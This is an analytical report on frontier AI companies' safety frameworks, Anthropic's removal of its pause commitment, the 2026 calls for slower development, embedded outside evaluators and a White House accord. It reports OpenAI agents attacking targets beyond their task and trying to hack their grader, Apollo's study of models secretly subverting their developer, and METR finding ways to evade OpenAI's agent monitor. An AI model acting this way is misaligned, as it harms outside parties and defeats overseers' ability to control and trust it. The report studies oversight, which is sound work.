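The later companies left out many of the demanding parts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between that score and the median was widest for governance (who decides and who checks), at 75% compared with 20%.

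Most of these companies copied the outline of a safety framework but left out the people who could overrule management. Managers who copied to make their models safer would probably have started with those people, since other industries have long experience with auditors and risk officers. The omission looks more like what DiMaggio and Powell expected of organisations that imitate one another to seem legitimate. However, Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field.

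The race to the top therefore led many companies to adopt safety frameworks, but few went on to compete on safety. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which could let them all lower their standards together.

### What the Seoul deadline explains

METR noted in August 2024 that only three of the 16 companies had a detailed framework before the Seoul summit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies have frameworks and that over half of the frameworks date from 2025. Since METR had already counted twelve by March 2025, at least seven companies must have published within about three months, around the Paris deadline. Nobody had made a breakthrough in testing that winter. A promise with a deadline is a more likely cause of this cluster than a gradual change of mind across the industry.

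The deadlines also prompted companies that already had a framework to act. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, where it planned to discuss the framework, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. It issued a second version on 4 February 2025. Three days later, OpenAI reported on its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

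The norm was weaker than this suggests, because signatories seem to have faced few consequences for breaking their promise. By December 2025, six of the original 16 had still not published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among them the French company Mistral, which missed the deadline set for the Paris summit. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

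The Seoul commitments also had less effect on what the companies wrote. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI all agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a dangerous model in extreme cases. But METR found no conditions for halting development in any of their four frameworks. Cohere's also had no conditions for halting deployment.

### Were the companies preparing for laws?

All twelve frameworks were public before California passed its frontier AI law and the European Union finished its code of practice, both later in 2025. But the companies could have expected laws. METR described its proposal in 2023 as a testbed for later regulation, and Amodei called Anthropic's policy a prototype for such regulation. A company that expects a law has a reason to publish its own version first, hoping legislators will copy it.

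The expectation of new laws doesn't explain the timing of the frameworks well. In October 2023 the British government said that the practices it recommended were not mandatory policy, and in early 2025 companies timed their frameworks to a summit rather than to legislation.

Laws have a clearer connection with later revisions. The Future of Life Institute noted that the five companies with fuller frameworks published them as American and European compliance deadlines approached. DeepMind's new threshold for manipulation might be an earlier example, because the European code names harmful manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. But OpenAI committed to the same code, and METR's December 2025 comparison still shows no such category in OpenAI's framework, so the code apparently left room for companies to list different risks. A company can also satisfy regulators in a separate document,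 as Anthropic now does, so a voluntary framework doesn't show everything a law has changed.

### The three that went first

Neither the Seoul deadline nor a law explains why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks early. In September 2023, the British technology secretary asked these three companies, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. All six replied, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also recommended "responsible capability scaling", its name for a framework of this kind. By the time of the Seoul summit, only three of the six, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, had detailed frameworks.

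All six companies had received the same government request, so it can't explain the difference between them, but their leaders' beliefs could well do so. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that the threats were likely to become very serious in the near future, and OpenAI was already planning for models "with AGI-level capabilities". People who expect such models soon have a reason to decide beforehand what they will do about them. But these labs were also among the closest to building the most capable models, and would have reached the thresholds early whatever their leaders believed. With only six companies, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

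Labs could adopt the frameworks while disagreeing about how dangerous AI was. METR designed its proposal to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would continue unless tests found a dangerous capability, so both groups only had to accept that tests could show whether such a capability was present. This helps explain how Meta and Anthropic, which disagree about much else, adopted frameworks with the same outline.

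Few people seem to have taken it for granted that reliable tests were possible. METR warned in its founding document that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team, told Axios in December 2023 that "We really need to have science", which the field lacked. Some people wanted an immediate pause instead. METR edited its proposal in October 2023 after readers worried that people would consider a conditional pause as good as an immediate, global one.

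Schneiberg and Clemens argue that people stop explaining what they take for granted. By that standard, the idea that tests would work was a hope rather than a cognitive rule. The narrower assumption that severe risks come in a few known kinds, which a company can list beforehand, comes closer to being one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified yet. Companies argue about which dangers belong on the list, but few explain in their frameworks how they would find one that isn't on it.

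### Why the frameworks outlasted confidence in thresholds

By February 2026 Anthropic had learned that tests often gave no clear answer, and it wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

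Defining the higher levels was just as hard. Amodei had said at Bletchley that Anthropic must define ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3. Nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards, the company said its higher levels were still largely undefined.

The ambiguity hurt Anthropic's political plans most. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument.

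Yet the leading labs kept their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its implied promise to pause, but it still uses thresholds. Two months later, Google DeepMind added more thresholds to spot less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn and colleagues explain. This is the kind of nearby search that Nelson and Winter described, in which firms look for changes close to what they already do.

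A framework can also work when the lab has little confidence in its tests. With Opus 4, Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the capability threshold, so reasonable suspicion was enough to trigger the safeguards. A lab can accept this while the safeguards are easy to adopt. But if the next safeguard would delay training for a year, the lab will want to know whether the danger is real, and the tests can't establish that.

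Vague wording also makes a framework easy to keep, because managers have little reason to abolish a policy that rarely delays a product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically lack the numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to put releasing a model ahead of their commitments when the two conflict.

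By 2026 California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require safety frameworks, so even a lab that had lost faith in thresholds would have had to publish a framework. This doesn't fully explain Anthropic's choice, because it complies with those laws largely through a separate document and could have scrapped its voluntary policy. Anthropic says it kept the policy because making safeguards a condition of launching a model had pushed its staff to build them faster. Amodei had described the same effect in 2023, when Anthropic's security and testing teams were hiring quickly to be ready before the first ASL-3 model. The teams needed a deadline, and having one worked even though nobody could later say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

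## Why did Anthropic drop its implied commitment to pause?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It justified this mainly by what it expected of its rivals, arguing that if a careful lab stops and the others carry on, the world may end up less safe. Labs rarely give a belief so openly as their reason for weakening a safety measure. But Anthropic also made the change when keeping the promise was about to become much more expensive.

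### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models already did.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more detailed. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and they weren't ready, the company would first look for a quicker substitute that was just as protective, such as blocking some answers or keeping the model's weights on an isolated network. If no substitute worked, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any new model that became as capable as the one it couldn't yet secure.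 Only inadequate security could trigger this pause, so once the weights were safe from theft, training could continue even if the filters for public release weren't finished.

The same version had an escape clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge how large the overall risk was and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. METR's 2023 proposal had suggested a stricter clause, which a company could use only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals. The company would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

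The escape clause relies on marginal risk, meaning the danger that one company's model adds to the danger that exists anyway. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose five labs each have a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers are invented). Each can argue that the other four already create a 7.8% risk, and that its own model raises this only to 9.6%. If all five accept that argument, the risk stays at 9.6%.

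### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general promise to pause, so the company no longer needed an escape clause.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are missing | Find a substitute, withdraw the model or pause training | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on rivals |
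| Standard for going ahead | Risk is below an acceptable level | The company explains why the benefits justify the risk |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic, mostly still undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Published information | Summaries of test results and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

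Anthropic now lists its own plans next to what it thinks every developer should do. For AI that could help with known biological weapons, the two nearly match because Anthropic already has most of the safeguards. They differ most for AI that could double the speed of AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI show that even the most powerful states couldn't steal the model, and that even the developer's own chief executive couldn't get round the rules on using it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its risk assessment. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

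The rewrite didn't lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic had loosened its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the month it first used that standard, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process model weights. It argued that bioweapon misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from theft of the model.

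The Roadmap is a list of non-binding safety goals on which Anthropic publicly grades itself. The company says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways round its bioweapon filters, and one goal was to build a method that did this at least as well as all the participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. So a goal can produce a safeguard without the threat of a pause, though here Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

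Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and must acknowledge in them when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and one designated officer normally approve a report. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's independent trust must approve it too. Anthropic can now make the marginal-risk argument in more situations, but more people have the power to reject it.

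### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 contains what is left of the pause commitment. It covers three situations.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a model as capable as its own most advanced one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
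| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that one rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the two-lab calculation above, this means holding when there is no close rival or when q, the chance that rivals hold, is close to one. It leaves out the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless or hard to judge. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies. The word "every" also makes the second promise hard to trigger, because Anthropic must be almost certain about each rival to be confident about all of them.

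Under the old policy, doubt about a model was a reason for caution, which is why Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without a clear test result. However, the company has no duty to delay under the new policy if it is unsure about its rivals.

Anthropic kept the three situations in later versions. After readers asked for clarification, it added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, is somewhat more open to pausing. It says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this is a statement of intention that nobody could accuse Anthropic of breaking.

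Perhaps more importantly, version 3.4 changed the definition of "highly capable" models, the only ones the first two promises cover. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept overall progress at its old pace. The company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research before either promise took effect.

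### The reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave

Anthropic published an official explanation, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer one of his own. The two accounts overlap, but Karnofsky emphasized flaws in the old policy much more.

| Reason | Who stressed it | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests rarely show clearly whether a model is dangerous | Both | Cognitive: a revised expectation about testing |
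| The US government puts competitiveness before safety rules | Mainly Anthropic | Regulatory: a missing formal rule |
| No company can build the strongest safeguards alone | Both | Economic and technical |
| The threat of a pause distorts planning and risk assessment | Karnofsky | Economic pressure that undermines a norm |
| People should judge a revised promise on its merits | Karnofsky | Normative |
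| Stopping alone could make the world less safe | Both | Cognitive: an expectation about rivals |

On the third reason, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

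The least obvious of the six arguments is Karnofsky's claim that the old policy discouraged staff from concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. He began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full time. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach one of the higher thresholds within two years. People at Anthropic understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky thought the company could achieve this in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so severely that it would amount to much the same thing. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore do their employer enormous harm. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models were still below it, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable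 judgements.

Anthropic's statements suggest that these judgements were getting harder. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing this threshold would not have forced a pause, because it required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the company had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals of their own. The next threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, required at least the level of security that Karnofsky considered out of reach.

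Besides removing the penalty, Anthropic could have made risk assessment more honest by letting people outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it moved only a little in that direction. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can criticise the company in public but can't stop it. Karnofsky defended the late start by saying that few suitable reviewers existed and nobody had much experience of such reviews.

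### Would Anthropic have kept the pause if it had trusted its rivals?

If Anthropic's managers had expected every leading lab to stop at the same threshold, the company would probably still have rewritten its policy. Tests would still have been ambiguous, security against powerful states would still have been out of reach, and staff would still have worked better towards goals they could achieve. But Anthropic would have had much less reason to remove the pause. The policy's appendix supports this, since Anthropic still promises to delay when its rivals can show that their models are safe.

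Even Karnofsky's point about incentives depends partly on the belief about rivals. He thought that declaring a threshold crossed would badly damage the company and do the public little good. A pause does the public little good only if other labs carry on and governments ignore the warning, and he expected both. He thought a company that stopped now would look deluded and over-alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

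The belief explains the timing less well, because it wasn't new. METR had discussed the danger of careful labs slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead in 2023, and Anthropic had its escape clause by May 2025. Karnofsky also said that he had not just discovered that strong regulation was unlikely, and that he didn't consider the catastrophic risk from current models high. But by 2026, keeping the promise was likely to hurt Anthropic more. In 2023 the thresholds for a long pause were far away. By 2026 a pause might have lasted years, and the company's revenue was growing fast.

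A lab driven by commercial interest would follow this pattern, making a promise while it costs little and withdrawing it when keeping it is about to become expensive. But someone who sincerely believes that pausing alone is harmful might also leave the promise in place until it begins to affect decisions. The two explanations are especially hard to separate here because close rivals make a pause expensive for Anthropic and also, in Anthropic's view, make it pointless. Records of the company's year of internal discussion could help. If the people who most wanted to drop the pause were those who trusted rivals least, regardless of what their shares were worth, that would be evidence of sincere belief.

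Anthropic openly states and argues for the view that rivals will carry on, so it isn't a cognitive rule in the strict sense. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise. Anthropic spends less effort defending the related assumption that a responsible developer loses its ability to do safety research if it falls behind.

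### Was it a broken promise?

Many people had taken the old policy for a binding promise. One critic said that Anthropic employees had described it that way more than a dozen times, as a means of keeping the company from giving in to temptation later. Others said that people had chosen their jobs because of it. They argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can revise the commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Some pointed out that senior people at Anthropic stood to become very rich when the company sold shares. Others objected that Anthropic treated the political climate as outside its control, when it could have told the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

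Defenders replied that Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and had a procedure for doing so that required the board's approval. Karnofsky said he had never expected such policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies build safeguards faster and to give legislators something to copy. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on that impression. He also thought it better to change the policy early and explain why than to abandon it when a pause fell due, which would lead other labs to conclude that safety promises last only while they are convenient.

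The critics are right about the wording, since "we commit to pause" is hard to read as a forecast. Anthropic is right that it followed its own procedure, and it withdrew the promise before it had required a pause. But by making an ordinary revision instead of using the escape clause, Anthropic avoided having to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and to campaign for the government to reduce it. Karnofsky doubted that using the clause would have alarmed anyone, because the evidence of danger was so unclear.

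Williams and Freund of GovAI would, on balance, rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but note that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They worry most that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

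That worry matters because labs act partly on what they expect of one another. A lab that was willing to pause if Anthropic did now has less reason to expect Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky thought little would be lost this way. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity, and that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old promise had little influence on rivals, but if he is wrong about even one of them, dropping the promise may have encouraged that company to press ahead, as Anthropic feared its rivals would.

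### A delay that Anthropic took alone

Anthropic held the same view in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company thought a pause by one lab would mostly give the lead to labs that didn't pause. Then on 30 November it announced a delay of its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's public release, with limits on its use by employees. Both report that the delay could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

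Neither the three situations in the policy nor a safety incident seems to have forced the six-week delay, which Amodei called proactive. Anthropic was therefore still willing to slow down somewhat on its own after removing its promise to pause. But the delay was far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared, and the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic will make a large sacrifice for safety.

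In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The February argument should also apply to that case, because less careful developers would carry on without Anthropic. Amodei apparently thinks that a company should refuse to build some systems whatever its rivals do, which is closer to the 2023 footnote than to version 3.0.

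Amodei also expects rivals to respond to a good example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. So Anthropic expects its rivals to copy its safeguards but to take advantage of its pauses. Both expectations can be true if rivals' responses depend on how much a measure would slow them down, since a rival can copy a filter without falling behind. A six-week delay falls somewhere between a safeguard and a pause, and Johnson reports that Anthropic meant it partly to nudge other frontier companies into calling for a larger halt.

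## What changed after lab leaders called for a slower pace?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four competing AI companies said within nine hours of one another that the most advanced AI should develop more slowly. They called this pacing, meaning they would slow the growth of AI's capabilities without stopping it. One of them was Dario Amodei, who in January had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators and briefly postponed some training, but neither had stopped building more capable models.

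### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

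He also thought a slowdown had become more useful. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little sense in it because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could hardly deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

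In the two-lab calculation above, this belief raises the value of both labs holding. If that value rose from 10 to 12, a lab would hold if it thought its rival was more than 43% likely to hold, down from 60%. A lab can therefore become more willing to hold without trusting its rivals more.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, ongoing access close to that of an employee.
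- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. The third step has easier and harder versions, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

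He still worried about China. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies were ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Dario Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman named a measure his own company would take, promising that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators.

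### The leaders who disagreed

Other executives responded over the next few days. The table draws on *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026), which sets out the main positions.

| Leader | View of a coordinated slowdown | How to make AI safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For, though progress would still be rapid | Federal standards, and action by labs in the meantime |
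| Elon Musk, xAI | For | Rivals review each new model for a week or two |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by industry |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but a handful of companies must not control it | Embedded evaluators; a say for other countries and academia |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each lab sets a safe pace for itself, with liability as an incentive |
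| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces, with no new laws |

Zuckerberg's and Huang's statements are clearer evidence of faith in market incentives than Meta's refusal to sign the European code. Zuckerberg said that every lab has an incentive to train its models safely and can do so alone. In the two-lab calculation, this amounts to saying that liability already imposes a penalty above 3, so a lab holds whatever it expects its rival to do. Amodei thinks the penalty is too small. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety in his second essay, at the end of November. A good estimate of what a lab would pay after a disaster would help settle this disagreement, but neither man gave one.

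That Saturday night, David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slower pace was another bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

His test is better at confirming that a lab is sincere than at showing that it isn't. A lab that slows down alone and loses customers gives good evidence that it means what it says. But a lab may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, as the lab in the calculation does whenever it expects its rival to proceed. Sacks himself was spreading the argument that American restraint would let adversaries catch up, which gives even a sincere lab a reason to refuse.

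### Did the leaders change their minds before the pressure began?

By 12 September, the industry was under considerable pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and other legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to address the issue. The midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

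Anthropic began to change its mind before the Hugging Face attack. In June, about three months before the rush in Congress, the company supported a pause in AI development if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In January, Amodei had already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. His September essay was therefore less of a reversal than it looked. He had revised his estimates of how fast AI was improving and what extra time could achieve, but his view of China had stayed much the same.

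Scientific American noted that the June statement came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics regarded such warnings as a business strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related point in September, when Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The leading company has more to gain from a slowdown than one that is trying to catch up. This fits Amodei's proposal and Zuckerberg's refusal, but it fits Musk's endorsement less well, since his company was not in the lead.

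OpenAI had also moved before Amodei published his essay, so Altman wasn't simply following him. Days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international ways to decide when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress. On the Friday, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the July attack, which gave the company legal and political reasons for caution as well as an intellectual one.

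The essay seems to have worked as a focal point, in Schelling's sense, by giving people with roughly compatible views one text to agree with on the same day. Each could then speak up without looking like the only one willing to fall behind. Musk had warned about AI for years and suggested over the summer that the heads of the labs should meet to discuss safety, and Hassabis had already proposed a standards body. A focal point would be a better explanation for four rivals speaking together than a sudden shared change of belief, because nobody is likely to change their view of AI's future in nine hours. It also fits the political explanation, because all four were facing the same Congress.

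### What the embedded evaluators got

Amodei promised that outside evaluators would do more than test finished models. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and they would check whether a lab kept its commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Without these evaluators, a lab that agreed to slow down would have to take its rivals' word that they were doing the same.

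Anthropic acted first. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. It also wrote that they must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company.

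OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, covers the main points of Anthropic's side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
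|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office, laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
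| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
| What the company can't do | Veto publication | Remove a finding only because it is unfavourable |

Both evaluators may tell readers about the redactions. Apollo can also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

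Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models haven't tried it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

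Those are serious questions, and OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate them. Still, Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The limit on publishing what employees say matters a good deal, because an evaluator would probably learn of internal safety warnings by talking to staff, and a company would have little reason to confirm them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a 29 September report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

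The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced results. In November METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Its access let it publish this disagreement just as Anthropic was selling shares, but METR can't overrule the company.

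On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. "Narrow" categories can evidently cover a great deal in an assessment of research speed, because the best evidence is also a trade secret. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down must therefore trust METR's judgement, as it can't check the data.

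Outside researchers had also found problems at OpenAI before these agreements. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, METR described how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its agents. They found several ways to evade it and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began testing. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The system they first tested predated the September essay, so the call for pacing can't explain all of the change.

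### An accord that says nothing about speed

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In this report's terms, the accord is a norm rather than a formal rule.

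The signatories agreed that companies should have four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

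Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. So did Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier. The two could sign because its four layers contain no limit on speed. The accord therefore shows that the companies could agree on auditing, but it is not evidence that they agreed on pacing.

The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised. A company could satisfy it with an outside auditor who had neither a desk nor access to internal discussions. When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

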